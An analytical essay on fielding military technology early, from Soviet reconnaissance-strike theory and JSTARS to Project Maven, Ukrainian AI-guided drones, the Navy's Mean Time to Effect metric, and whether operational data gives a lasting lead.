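Soviet plans for a war in Europe called for attacking in waves, with the later ones driving through gaps the first had opened. In the mid-1970s, NATO realized that its conventional forces could not hold against this and looked for ways to hit the later waves before they arrived. In 1978 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began a programme called Assault Breaker. It combined an airborne radar, Pave Mover, with missiles that could carry guided submunitions 100 to 120 km. By December 1982, tests in New Mexico had shown that the idea was feasible.

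The Soviet General Staff closely followed Western plans for new weapons, and from 1978 its journals published a great many articles on them. But Dima Adamsky argues in *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, a chapter of his book *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010), that the Soviets were doing more than reacting, since their theorists had started to discuss how new electronics would affect war before those plans took shape. They could also draw on the vocabulary of their own 1930s theory about striking an enemy through the whole depth of his position.

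Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977, argued that the new conventional weapons were a "military-technical revolution" on the scale of tanks and nuclear weapons. Soviet writers expected a guided weapon to destroy its target 60% to 90% of the time. In 1984 Ogarkov wrote that conventional weapons would become at least ten times as destructive, with effects close to those of weapons of mass destruction. Soviet forces tried out these ideas in large exercises from 1980, and in 1983 they rehearsed a war in which both sides had guided weapons.

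The Soviets seem to have overrated the American equipment. American analysts cited by Adamsky thought the Soviets gave the United States far more credit than the Assault Breaker tests justified. American specialists treated the reconnaissance-strike complex as a purely Soviet idea, although a Soviet military dictionary defined it as a foreign term.

Andrew Marshall ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compares American and rival forces over the long term, and he noticed how worried the Soviets were. In his foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), he recalls that his office thought it useful to worry them more by investing further. A demonstration can therefore affect a rival before anyone fields the system, although it is hard to say how much this one changed Soviet decisions.

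### Why the Soviet Union did not build it

The CIA judged in 1985 that Soviet computer technology was up to ten years behind American technology. Ogarkov wrote in the mid-1980s that the new weapons were not yet available in large enough numbers to change how the army fought.

He had also lost his political support. He had opposed the invasion of Afghanistan and quarrelled with the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, over weapons purchases and control of the General Staff. In September 1984 the leadership moved him to a command in Poland. When Mikhail Gorbachev took power the next year, the economy was failing and could not support the large increase in military spending that the General Staff wanted.

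In Afghanistan, Soviet forces managed to connect reconnaissance, command and firepower only in a few local operations. A guerrilla war was a poor test of ideas meant for tank armies in Europe, but the failure fits Adamsky's view that the Soviet Union lacked the equipment to put its theory into practice.

Adamsky compares the Soviet Union with the United States and Israel, and attributes the differences largely to culture. In the American chapter, *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, he says the Pentagon took almost a decade to accept the Soviet view of weapons that Americans had invented. Israel combined Soviet principles with American technology sooner, in Lebanon in 1982, according to *Book review/Compte rendu*, a scholarly review of his book. The Israelis used drones and other sensors to find Syrian air-defence missiles, and destroyed most of those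 in the Bekaa Valley in a day. The theory then spread through the Israeli army in fashionable jargon that few officers understood, and the reviewer calls the results disastrous.

Culture may explain part of this, but three countries are too few to show how much. A simpler explanation for the Soviet head start in theory is that an army facing a new weapon has a strong reason to work out what it could do. The country that owns the weapon can fit it into existing plans and put off that question, as the US Air Force largely did with guided bombs after Vietnam.

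### From Vietnam to satellite guidance

A laser-guided bomb has a sensor in its nose that detects laser light reflected from the target, and fins that steer the bomb towards it. An aircraft has to keep the laser on the target until the bomb lands. Between February 1972 and February 1973, the US Air Force dropped nearly 10,500 of these bombs in South-East Asia. More than 5,100 (about 49%) were direct hits, and about half of another 4,000 landed within 25 feet. In the autumn of 1944, only about 7% of the bombs the American Eighth Air Force dropped on Europe landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point.

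The bombs still had serious limits. Crews released most of them in a dive while looking at the target through a gunsight, so they needed clear weather and had to know roughly where to look.

Nearly 20 years later, guided weapons still made up less than 8% of the munitions used in the 1991 air campaign. American aircraft also dropped more than 210,000 unguided munitions. But the guided weapons did much more than their share of the damage. F-117s flew 2% of the sorties and struck 40% of the strategic targets, and a Pentagon study found that a ton of guided munitions typically achieved as much as 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones.

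American forces did far worse against mobile targets. Watts notes that they almost never managed to destroy Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, even when a launcher revealed its position by firing near an aircraft. In his view, the United States had most of the parts of a reconnaissance-strike complex in 1991 but had not yet connected them.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, more than 60% of the munitions used in the air campaign were guided. Much of the increase over earlier wars came from the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that steers an ordinary bomb by satellite signals so it can hit a fixed target through cloud. The kit cost about $27,000, compared with about $1.4 million for a Tomahawk cruise missile.

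The air force also committed to JDAM early. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Air Force Rationale for JDAM Production Decision* (1997) that the service signed the first production contract in April 1997, though operational testing was not due to start until September. The contract was for low-rate production, which limited how many faulty kits the air force could end up with. By late 2001 the kits were in such demand that American forces used about half of the stock of 10,000 in nine weeks over Afghanistan. Manufacturers raised output from 750 a month to 2,000 within a year, and a second production line later brought it to 5,000.

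Other parts of the plan did badly. The army eventually got a missile with submunitions that could hunt tanks by sound, much like those planned under Assault Breaker, but each missile cost nearly $1.7 million and the army had only 75 in stock in 2007. The air force developed a small flying weapon that could search up to 100 square kilometres and attack what it found without human approval, but decided not to produce it because of qualms about losing human oversight.

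### Two unfinished radar aircraft

The best American example of fielding a system early is the Joint Surveillance Target Attack Radar System (JSTARS), which grew out of the Pave Mover radar. A secondhand Boeing 707 carried a long radar under its fuselage and sent the pictures to a set of trucks. The radar could show vehicles moving over a wide area or map stationary objects in detail. In 1990 there were two prototypes, and the air force did not expect the system to be fully in service until 1997.

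General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded American forces in the Gulf, at first decided against using JSTARS because air force representatives had persuaded him it wasn't ready. Stewart's *JSTARS Arrives in Saudi Arabia (12 JAN 1991)* describes how his intelligence chief, Jack Leide, raised the matter again after a chance meeting at the officers' club. Leide argued that no other system could see far enough into Iraqi territory to show how the Republican Guard would respond to a ground attack. He also said that sending it early would leave time to deal with its weaknesses before the attack. Schwarzkopf changed his mind in mid-December and wanted it working by 15 January.

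*Joint STARS Does Its Stuff* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1991) reports that the manufacturer, Grumman, spent three weeks rushing to give both Joint STARS aircraft the same hardware and software. The services had no trained operators in reserve, and took some privates straight from basic training. Technicians took under ten days to fit and test a data link that was not due for flight tests until 1992. Tagg's *JSTARS plays critical role in Operation Desert Storm* (2015) reports that army and air force operators were still training together on the 17-hour flight to Saudi Arabia. The colonel in charge of the army's team admitted that on the first mission they had "no idea what we were looking at".

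One of the two aircraft flew every night of the war. The magazine reports 54 missions and more than 600 flying hours, while the army's historians count 49, perhaps because they leave out some flights. Crews changed their procedures after each mission. They found that the radar picked up barbed wire blowing in the wind, and they discovered roads missing from their maps by watching convoys repeatedly take the same route.

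The JSTARS radar was especially useful when Iraqi forces attacked the Saudi town of Khafji on 29 January. It showed that no large reinforcements were following, so commanders could treat the attack as limited and keep to their main plan. It also guided aircraft to Iraqi supply vehicles, 70% of which were destroyed. But the U.S. Army Intelligence Center of Excellence's *JSTARS Contributes to Battle of Khafji (29 JAN 1991)* (2026) says the attack surprised the defenders. For a week, JSTARS had tracked Iraqi troops moving towards the border, but the defenders had mistaken the movement for an exercise.

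Several things made it possible for a prototype to succeed:

- **Contractors.** Four of the 18 people on each flight worked for Grumman, and every ground station had a technician from Motorola. The air force had no supply of spare parts, and the magazine says it could not have kept the aircraft flying without the contractors.
- **Terrain.** The Iraqi army moved in large armoured formations across open desert with few civilians about.
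- **Air supremacy.** Iraqi fighters could not threaten a slow airliner full of engineers, and allied aircraft could attack whatever it found almost at once.
- **A low cost of failure.** If the radar had broken down, commanders would mostly have been left with the intelligence they already had.

Most of the praise for JSTARS came from officers who had run the programme or argued for sending it, but the evidence from Khafji is fairly specific. If the United States had waited until 1997 to use the aircraft, it would also have missed the 1991 war. In that sense JSTARS is a stronger argument for early fielding than the Me 262, since the United States needed two aircraft for six weeks and had experts to keep them working.

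The war did not speed up the system's development. About a quarter of the work remained, including repair manuals, simulators and software for built-in tests, and the programme's managers kept to their original schedule. They did learn from combat that the aircraft needed more communications capacity. The war also saved the programme politically, because critics had been questioning the need for the radar as the Soviet threat faded.

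The later record was more mixed. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in September 1996, and GAO objected in *Joint STARS Production Decision* (1996) that the system had not been shown to be effective and suitable for operations. In *Tactical Intelligence* (1997), GAO added that the system's performance in testing and in Bosnia did not support the decision. Bosnia was mountainous, and Tagg agrees that it was a much harder place to use the radar. Success in a desert may have made the buyers too confident about its performance elsewhere.

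### How long the lead lasted

In July 1992 Andrew Krepinevich, an army officer on Marshall's staff, finished the assessment that introduced Ogarkov's revolution to much of the Pentagon. Krepinevich saw the Gulf War, like Cambrai, as a glimpse of what was coming. American forces had needed nearly six months to connect their systems, and even then achieved only a fraction of what was possible. He thought the United States might extend its near-monopoly for a while, but called a long-term monopoly "impractical". Japan and Germany already had the technology and money to compete fully, and France, Russia and China might follow within 20 years.

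The monopoly lasted longer than many people expected. In 2013 Watts found that the United States still had a virtual monopoly on long-range precision strike. *While We Can* (2015), a report from the Center for a New American Security, credits the United States with nearly 30 years of unrivalled advantage in conventional weapons.

The length of the American lead depends on what counts as catching up. By the early 2010s, China's missile forces could hit fixed targets in Taiwan accurately, and in 2015 Russia fired cruise missiles at Syria from ships in the Caspian Sea. The lead against fixed targets therefore lasted roughly 20 to 25 years if it began with the Gulf War, or 10 to 15 years if it began with effective use at scale in about 2003, when most American air munitions were guided. The United States may still be ahead in finding and hitting moving targets on the other side of the world.

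Germany's edge in armoured warfare lasted about two and a half years. One reason the American lead in precision strike lasted longer is that any country with a large motor industry could build tanks, but few could make the computers, sensors and satellites that precision strike needs. Russia did not have a full set of navigation satellites again until 2011. Watts puts more weight on the difficulty of making everything work together in combat, which takes trained people as well as equipment. American forces got a great deal of practice in Iraq, Serbia and Afghanistan, and then spent years hunting individual terrorists. That hunt pushed their special forces to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it.

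The individual parts spread more easily. By 2013 at least ten countries, including Iran, were making short-range guided weapons. The US Army was developing a guidance kit, priced at under $3,000, that screws into an ordinary artillery shell and cuts its typical miss at 30 km from 260 metres to about 30 metres. Anyone who already knows where a target is can use such weapons without a network of radar aircraft and command posts.

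The comparison with tanks is also partly unfair, because Germany's enemies were at war with it and had to catch up or lose, while no country faced that pressure from the United States after 1991. Russia had little money, and Watts says Britain and France had the technical ability but would not spend the money. Part of the American lead therefore reflects how little others wanted to compete, the same difficulty critics found in Horowitz's theory.

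### The weakness of the opponents

Watts points out that by 2013 American forces had also never fought an enemy with guided weapons of its own, not even short-range rockets and artillery. In 1991 Iraq had a large army but left much of it dug into open desert without control of the air. Krepinevich thought the Iraqis could have taken many unsophisticated steps to make precision strikes harder, such as using decoys, tunnels, electronic interference and greater mobility. He expected later opponents to take them.

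The weapons were still very effective against the enemies the United States fought, and they might have deterred stronger countries from fighting. But 20 years without a serious rival is weak evidence that the advantage would have survived a determined attempt to counter it. When Russia jammed satellite signals in Ukraine, American guided shells that had been highly accurate began to miss.

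## What a force learns by using a system

The United States learned how badly Russian jamming affected its guided shells because Ukrainian gunners were firing them in a war. Engineers could have learned this on a test range only if they had guessed how, and how strongly, Russia would jam. This is the main argument for fielding a system early. Laboratory tests involve no enemy, and testers mostly check for problems they have already thought of. Soldiers use equipment at night, in mud and for jobs its makers never intended, so they find faults and uses that the makers missed. If the fault is in software, engineers can correct it in days and send the new version to every unit. On this view, six more months of testing cannot replace six months of use, because testers and soldiers learn different things.

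Some units have learned this way. In 2006 American forces in Iraq began flying drones alongside Apache helicopters. The commander of the brigade involved said this raised the share of successful missions from 80% to as much as 95%, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study by a former army aviation officer.

### From a fault to a fix

Suppose the army's drone-spotting software misses an attack drone in sleet. A soldier sees the drone and reports it, and the system saves the footage. An engineer works out that wet snow on the lens blurs small objects, and retrains the model on pictures taken in sleet. Testers run the new version on old footage to check that it hasn't become worse at something else, and then the units install it. The steps are use, recording the outcome, diagnosis, correction, retesting and redeployment. The army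 as a whole learns from the miss only if every step succeeds, though the soldiers who were there may learn something either way.

iHLS reports that American naval aircraft, drones and ships cannot transmit data fast enough, so much of the information they collect stays on board.

A worse problem is that some errors go unnoticed. If an attack drone gets through and explodes, everybody knows the software missed it. But if a targeting system labels a farmer's lorry as a missile launcher and an aircraft destroys it, the pictures afterwards show only a burnt-out vehicle. Unless somebody reaches the site or a witness comes forward, the force will probably record the strike as a hit, and engineers who train the next version on that record will teach it to make the same mistake. The same happens when the system fails to flag a real launcher, because nobody goes to look.

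People may also notice a fault without the organization acting on it. From 2014 the US Army paired Apaches with an older drone, the Shadow, which took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that the helicopters could. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. Steckler, whose squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the pairing, says that junior leaders had few ways to report problems and that the army tended to promote people who reported success. The army was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme.

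Corrections can also do harm. When developers of self-driving cars trained their models on crash data, the cars swerved so violently that they crashed more often. This is why corrections need a retest, the easiest step to drop when people are in a hurry. Even a good correction has to reach the people who need it. During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

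### How fast common faults disappear

Engineers have a simple model of how a machine improves while people use it and fix what breaks. James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed the pattern in the early 1960s, and the US Army statistician Larry Crow later developed the statistics. If *t* is the total hours of use and *N(t)* is the number of failures so far, then

*N(t) = λt^β*

The constant λ sets the scale, and β describes how well the fixing works. Failures become rarer if β is below 1, while a β of 1 means they keep coming at the same rate and there is no learning. The failure rate at any moment is the slope of the curve, λβt^(β−1). The average time between failures is the reciprocal of that rate, so it is proportional to t^(1−β). With β = 0.6, ten times the hours lengthens the time between failures by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5.

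The table shows this for an invented system with λ = 1.

| Total hours of use | Failures so far | Hours between failures at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 251 | 66 |

The model gives some support to fielding early, because reliability improves fastest in the first few hundred hours of use. It gives less support to the idea that the first mover stays ahead. With equally good engineers, a force with twice its rival's hours has a system that runs only about a third longer between failures (2^0.4 is about 1.3). The rival can also add hours quickly by fielding more copies.

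The model depends on somebody recording each failure and finding its cause, and on conditions staying roughly the same. An army that moves its drone-spotting software from a desert to a forest may lose some of the improvement.

### Why rare disasters are different

A force can't find a very rare failure by fixing whatever goes wrong each week. Suppose the army wants to be 95% confident that its software mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy drone less than 1% of the time. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a mistake would be 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5% at 299 trials, so the army needs about 300 trials without a mistake. If the software makes one mistake, the army needs about 470 trials in all. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 trials without a mistake.

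These trials have to resemble real use, and strictly speaking the count starts again when engineers change the model. A force that updates its software every day may be removing common faults quickly while never running one version long enough to show that it is safe from rare ones. Wide use produces 300 trials quickly, but any failures affect real people, and the trials count only if someone finds out what happened in each one.

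Whether a 1% error rate is acceptable also depends on how often the system is used. At that rate, a system that picks 1,000 targets a day could pick ten wrong ones.

### Project Maven from 2017 to 2024

The longest American experiment in learning by fielding AI is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to help analysts search drone video. According to Allen (2017), outside experts had advised the department to begin with a narrow problem where lives were not at stake and occasional failures would not be disastrous. People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets.

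The software went to an undisclosed location in the Middle East that December. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reports that after a few days it was identifying people, cars and buildings correctly about 60% of the time. The team revised it six times in about eight days, and accuracy rose to around 80%. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the location had more scrub, fewer buildings and different animals than the team's archived training video. This is a good example of what a force can learn from early use, because no laboratory had the right pictures. The figures are rough, though, and the article doesn't explain how the team counted errors.

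The improvement did not carry over to other places. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of a book on Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, says that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had only a 30% success rate in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against dusty ground. In Ukraine, the models performed poorly with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. Manson says in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that Microsoft, one of the suppliers, found finer categories too hard at an early stage and reduced them to two, people and vehicles. A model with only those categories might score better, but it cannot help a commander distinguish fighters from children.

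Manson says the models improved a good deal once the United States began helping Ukraine find Russian equipment in 2022. In one case, the Americans identified a target as a mobile missile launcher, and Ukrainian forces hit it 18 minutes after hearing about it.

By then Maven had grown into the Maven Smart System, a map-based program made mainly by the data company Palantir. It combines reports from many sensors, marks possible targets, suggests which weapon to use and sends the request up the chain of command for approval. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop it in a series of exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that a targeting team of about 20 people could match the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq War. However, the smaller team did this in exercises, without an enemy trying to deceive it.

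### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that the two countries were hitting more targets a day than in any campaign of recent decades. The White House said American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets after 38 days.

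An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran part of Maven, said image recognition had raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude, a language model from Anthropic, reportedly raised it to 5,000. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces the fivefold gain to an anonymous official in Manson's book, so it is hard to check.

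Even if the figure is right, American forces could not use most of that capacity. They struck an average of about 340 targets a day over the 38 days. Park explains in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* that the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day after the tenth day because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. The original list of targets was probably also running out, and staff needed time to identify and verify new ones. Choosing targets faster makes little difference once a force can't attack or verify them any faster.

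Steckler judges that the faster strikes brought neither strategic success nor a change in how the United States fights. He compares them to the bombing of Vietnam, where the number of sorties was a notoriously poor measure of progress. Blaming Maven for the strategy would be unfair, since a targeting program can work perfectly in a badly planned war. But a commander who measures progress by targets struck will learn how to strike more targets, which may not be what wins the war.

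The dispute over errors is harder to settle. According to Defense One (2026), a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. Democracy Now! reported at the end of March that the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a part, and Steckler wrote in August that the strike was under formal investigation. The White House said every target in its count was a legitimate military target. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* notes that The New York Times and other news organizations reported the destruction of civilian buildings, which critics blamed on too much reliance on AI.

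None of this shows that Maven caused the Minab strike. Bad intelligence has led to strikes on the wrong building in many earlier wars, and a person may have made this mistake without software. The public evidence that Maven is accurate is also thin. CSIS says the system can speed up decisions without losing rigour because people can check the AI's labels on screen, but that doesn't show how carefully they did so at 1,000 targets a day. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss the system's performance in Iran with Al-Monitor (2026). In an NPR interview by Burnett and Kelly (2026), Manson said people had told her that the capacity for error could be limited rather well, and that this needed continual testing.

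Journalists noticed Minab because so many people died at a school. If 1% of the 13,000 targets were wrong, that would be about 130 mistakes, most of them probably at places no reporter visited. The Pentagon has surely learned a lot in Iran about running Maven at high speed, but it may have learned much less about how often the system was wrong.

### Drones in Ukraine

Small attack drones give much better feedback. The pilot watches through the drone's camera until it hits or misses, and a second drone often films the result. A failure may cost only a few hundred dollars, and crews can fly again the same day.

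Both sides have learned quickly under these conditions. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, reports that the makers of the Lancet, a Russian drone that circles until it finds a target, respond within weeks to operators' complaints about its range, explosive charge or communications. Russia claims that Lancets hit 77.7% of the time, but Ruzic concedes that secrecy makes the failure rate hard to verify. Ukraine now tests and approves unmanned systems in as little as two weeks, down from one to two years. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if equipment goes bad at the front, "we simply stop using it."

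American drones did badly at first. The Switchblade, a small drone that explodes on its target, had not been tested enough against electronic warfare and could not cope with the heavy Russian jamming. Steckler says that some American firms recovered by developing and testing their products at the front and making them easy to mass-produce. Drones from companies backed by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, have flown thousands of missions there. One of them, the Bumblebee, can steer itself in the last part of an attack and had completed more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025. Russian specialists who took apart captured Bumblebees praised the components.

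This recovery came partly from other companies' new designs, so it doesn't show that the Switchblade itself matured through use. The number of flights also doesn't show how many hit their targets. But the firms that did well had worked close to the fighting, and they probably couldn't have learned as much about Russian jamming anywhere else.

The best data on AI concern guidance. Jamming usually breaks the link between pilot and drone near the target. With AI guidance, the pilot picks the target, and the drone keeps heading for it if the link fails. A module for this costs about $300. According to a March 2025 report cited by Steckler, 10–20% of drones reach their target without AI assistance and 70–80% do with it. Steckler adds that the strikes are still not very precise. The comparison may also overstate the AI's effect if better pilots tend to get the AI-guided drones, since one analyst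 thinks that at least 80% of a mission's success depends on the pilot. However, pilot skill alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

In some cases, the most effective response to jamming was a fibre-optic cable rather than AI. Many crews now fly drones that trail a long cable, which nobody can jam. Ukraine's commanders resisted the idea because it looked primitive, until demand from the front changed their minds.

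Ruzic, who favours faster fielding, thinks a country at peace can't copy Ukraine's whole system. The system depends on a threat to national survival that makes people accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Other armies could still copy parts of it, such as placing engineers with combat units.

### The Navy's Mean Time to Effect

The US Navy has tried to measure how fast it learns. Acting Secretary Hung Cao signed its *Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence* in July 2026. According to the strategy, as quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*, "the force that learns and adapts faster will dominate its enemy" in a long war. The strategy sets out a five-stage cycle in which the Navy collects data from ships, sensors and weapons, moves it to where people can work on it, decides who may see it, develops software or analysis from it, and then tests and uses the result, which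 produces new data. The main measure is Mean Time to Effect, which The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes as the time from capturing new data to a concrete military response or adaptation.

Cao wrote in his foreword, quoted in DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026), that naval forces had defeated hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its allies that year. Defending a ship is good for learning because the crew soon knows whether a missile got through.

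The measure can show where delays occur, as MeriTalk points out, because each stage depends on the one before and can be timed separately. Domino, a software company that worked on a Navy mine-hunting project, claims in *Mean time to effect* (2026) that the time needed to retrain the project's models fell from 12 months to 6 days. Previously, the Navy could improve an underwater drone's ability to recognize objects only when the drone came in for maintenance. Domino gives no figures for whether the retrained models find more mines.

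Mean Time to Effect has the same weakness. It measures how quickly the Navy responds, so a harmful correction can improve the score as much as a good one, and skipping a retest improves it too. The clock starts when the Navy captures data, so errors nobody records don't count. A second number would help, such as the share of updates that reduced errors in a later test. No such measure appears in public accounts of the strategy. Navy teams were due to start reporting their performance in the last quarter of 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how they will use the metric.

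### Limited trials and general release

"Fielding early" can mean either a limited field trial or a general release. In a limited trial, a few units use the system in real operations while engineers record what happens, and the units can go back to the old method if it fails. In a general release, every unit gets the system, and what the force learns depends mostly on which users report problems.

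Most of the good evidence for learning by fielding comes from limited trials. Maven began with one type of small drone, while analysts corrected the software's labels and a team revised it almost daily. JSTARS was also tried on a small scale, with two prototypes in the Gulf War. The 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System in 90-day cycles timed to fit its exercises, which began with simulations and ended with units firing live ammunition at practice targets. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports at least ten rounds of this process. In one case, soldiers noticed that the software was getting worse as the weather changed, and the developers improved it.

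In exercises like these, the organizers know what every practice target really is, so they can count mistakes that would go undetected in a bombing campaign. The argument for early fielding tends to overlook this advantage over war. War is better for revealing unexpected enemy behavior, and a force probably needs both kinds of experience.

Ukraine is the main exception, as it has released new drones widely after very little testing. This works fairly well because the drones are cheap, failures are obvious and crews can throw a bad model away. The results were worse when the United States rushed the M-16 rifle into wide use in Vietnam, because marines couldn't discard it and had to fight with a weapon that often failed. A targeting system used by a whole command is more like the rifle than the drone, because staff who have reorganized their work around it cannot easily stop using it during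 a war.

American policy is moving towards general release. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, note that in May 2026 the Pentagon went from one to eight suppliers of frontier models on its most secret networks, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. A year earlier, it had ordered its testing office's staff to be cut by nearly 74%. They also report that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which were meant to provide evidence from near-operational use.

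In a limited trial, a few units may use a system for months without encountering a one-in-a-thousand failure. But a limited trial can start as soon as a general release could. The army with the drone-spotting software could give it to three platoons this month, each in a different climate, with recorders running and the old method still available. It would learn most of what a general release would reveal about common faults, with much less risk. The other platoons would have to wait, which matters most if they are already under attack.

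## Whether operational data builds a growing lead

The army would get back far more recordings if it gave its drone-spotting software to every platoon than if it tried the software with three platoons in three climates. Some supporters of early fielding think this extra data makes the first mover's lead grow by itself. More systems in use produce more data, engineers use the data to train better models, and units use the better models more, which produces still more data. These supporters expect a rival that starts later to have less data at every stage and fall further behind. Oleksandr Dmitriev, the founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects drone video, has made perhaps the boldest version of this claim. He told Reuters, in an interview quoted by Gizmodo, that an AI taught with two million hours of video "will become something supernatural".

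### What has to go right

Data builds a lead in this way only if several conditions hold. The force has to keep, label and transmit its recordings, and developers need permission to use them. The next war has to be similar enough to the one in which the recordings were made. The rival must also be unable to get equivalent data, or the leader's models will improve without giving it a lead.

The idea that better models bring more use fits internet companies better than armies. A better search engine takes users from its competitors, so the leader gains data that the others lose. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) gives Google as an example of a similar lead. In 2003 Google unveiled a system for processing data on a scale nobody had managed before. Competitors had nothing similar until free software called Hadoop appeared, and by then Google was using newer versions of its own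 tools. But a better American drone does not stop China from flying Chinese ones. How much a force uses its systems depends mainly on how many it can buy and whether it is at war.

### What ten times the data is worth

Each additional recording also tends to help less than the one before. Researchers often describe this with a power law. If *D* is the amount of training data and *E* is the error, then

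*E = aD^−b*

The constant *a* sets the scale, and the exponent *b* describes how fast errors fall as data grows. Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that *b* was about 0.095 for language models large enough to make use of all the data. They measured error as loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. With that exponent, ten times the data reduces the loss by about 20% (10^−0.095 ≈ 0.80), and halving the loss takes about 1,500 times the data.

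Suppose the same curve applied to drone-spotting, and the leading army's software missed 10 of every 100 drones. The table shows how many a rival with less data would miss. The last column uses an invented exponent of 0.3, because the true figure varies between tasks.

| Rival's data, compared with the leader's | Drones missed if *b* = 0.095 | Drones missed if *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 10.7 | 12.3 |
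| A tenth | 12.4 | 20.0 |
| A hundredth | 15.5 | 39.8 |

With the language-model exponent, a rival with a tenth of the leader's data misses only slightly more drones, 12.4 to the leader's 10. If both armies then collect ten times as much data, the rival misses 10 and the leader 8, so the gap shrinks from 2.4 drones to 2. The gap would grow only if the leader's data grew much faster than the rival's. With the steeper exponent, the rival misses twice as many drones as the leader, which could decide a battle.

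Newer measurements for images give mixed results. In *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models*, Wickrema, Mace and colleagues (2025) trained models on satellite pictures for tasks that included detecting objects. They did the work at MITRE, a non-profit research organization that works for the US government. Loss followed a power law from 5,000 images to a million and had not levelled off, while models with 20 times as many parameters did hardly any better. This is good evidence that more data can still help a lot. However, the pictures came from commercial satellites and the labels came automatically from a public map, so getting this data did not require fielding a weapon.

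Other models stop improving much sooner. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a model that learned by imitating recorded driving gained little after about 20,000 scenes. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that errors in visual tasks fall towards a floor as the data grows. Drone-spotting plausibly has such a floor, since a distant drone may be only three pixels wide however many pictures the model has trained on. Steckler reports that the kind of detection model usually fitted to drones has roughly stopped improving on the main benchmarks, and that the best models small enough to run on such devices do about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. These drones might therefore gain more from a better chip than from training on another year of video.

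A force also cannot easily predict how much data it will need. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022) tested several curves besides the power law on tasks including object detection and found them all suitable for estimating performance. But a small error in predicting accuracy can cause a large error in the estimate of how much data to collect.

### Waymo's recordings

Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, has the kind of operational data that armies would like. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used between 450,000 and 500,000 hours of driving, cut into nearly 60 million short segments. As they increased the computing power used for training, the model's loss fell along a power law and its driving in simulation improved. For the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language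 model. They suspect this is partly because a driving model needs a lot of data to cover less common situations. If so, average error rates understate the value of a large collection, because the additional hours help most with unusual cases.

Steckler points out that Waymo's data comes from the same places where its cars will drive, and that no comparable data exists for unfamiliar battlefields. Even with its data, Waymo employs remote staff to help its cars in difficult situations.

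In the study, Waymo used only data from miles that human safety drivers drove manually. An army could similarly put recorders on crewed vehicles and hand-flown drones and get much of the data without fielding immature AI. But it would not learn which mistakes the AI makes in real use, or how the enemy behaves once it knows the AI is there.

### A model trained on the wrong war

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which people use it. During training, a model learns whatever patterns happen to separate a tank from a lorry in its pictures, and these may include the colour of the ground or the angle of the light. When those change, it can fail on objects that a person would recognize at once, as Maven did when its users took it from Afghanistan to the Philippines. Darkness can matter too, and the detector in *YOLO-Drone* (2025)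 was least accurate on pictures taken at night.

Operational data can also become outdated when the enemy alters its equipment. Elena Davlikanova, writing for CEPA, a think tank in Washington, notes that Russian crews add cages, improvised armour and camouflage to their vehicles, so a model trained on older images may not recognize a tank.

A war over Taiwan would differ from Iraq, Iran and Ukraine in most of these ways. American forces would be looking for landing ships in haze and rough water and for missile launchers on the Chinese mainland, and the radios and jammers would be Chinese. Twenty years of video of pickup trucks in the desert would help very little. Records from the fighting with Iran are probably more useful, because a missile flying at a ship looks fairly similar on radar anywhere. But China's missiles are more varied, and many are faster.

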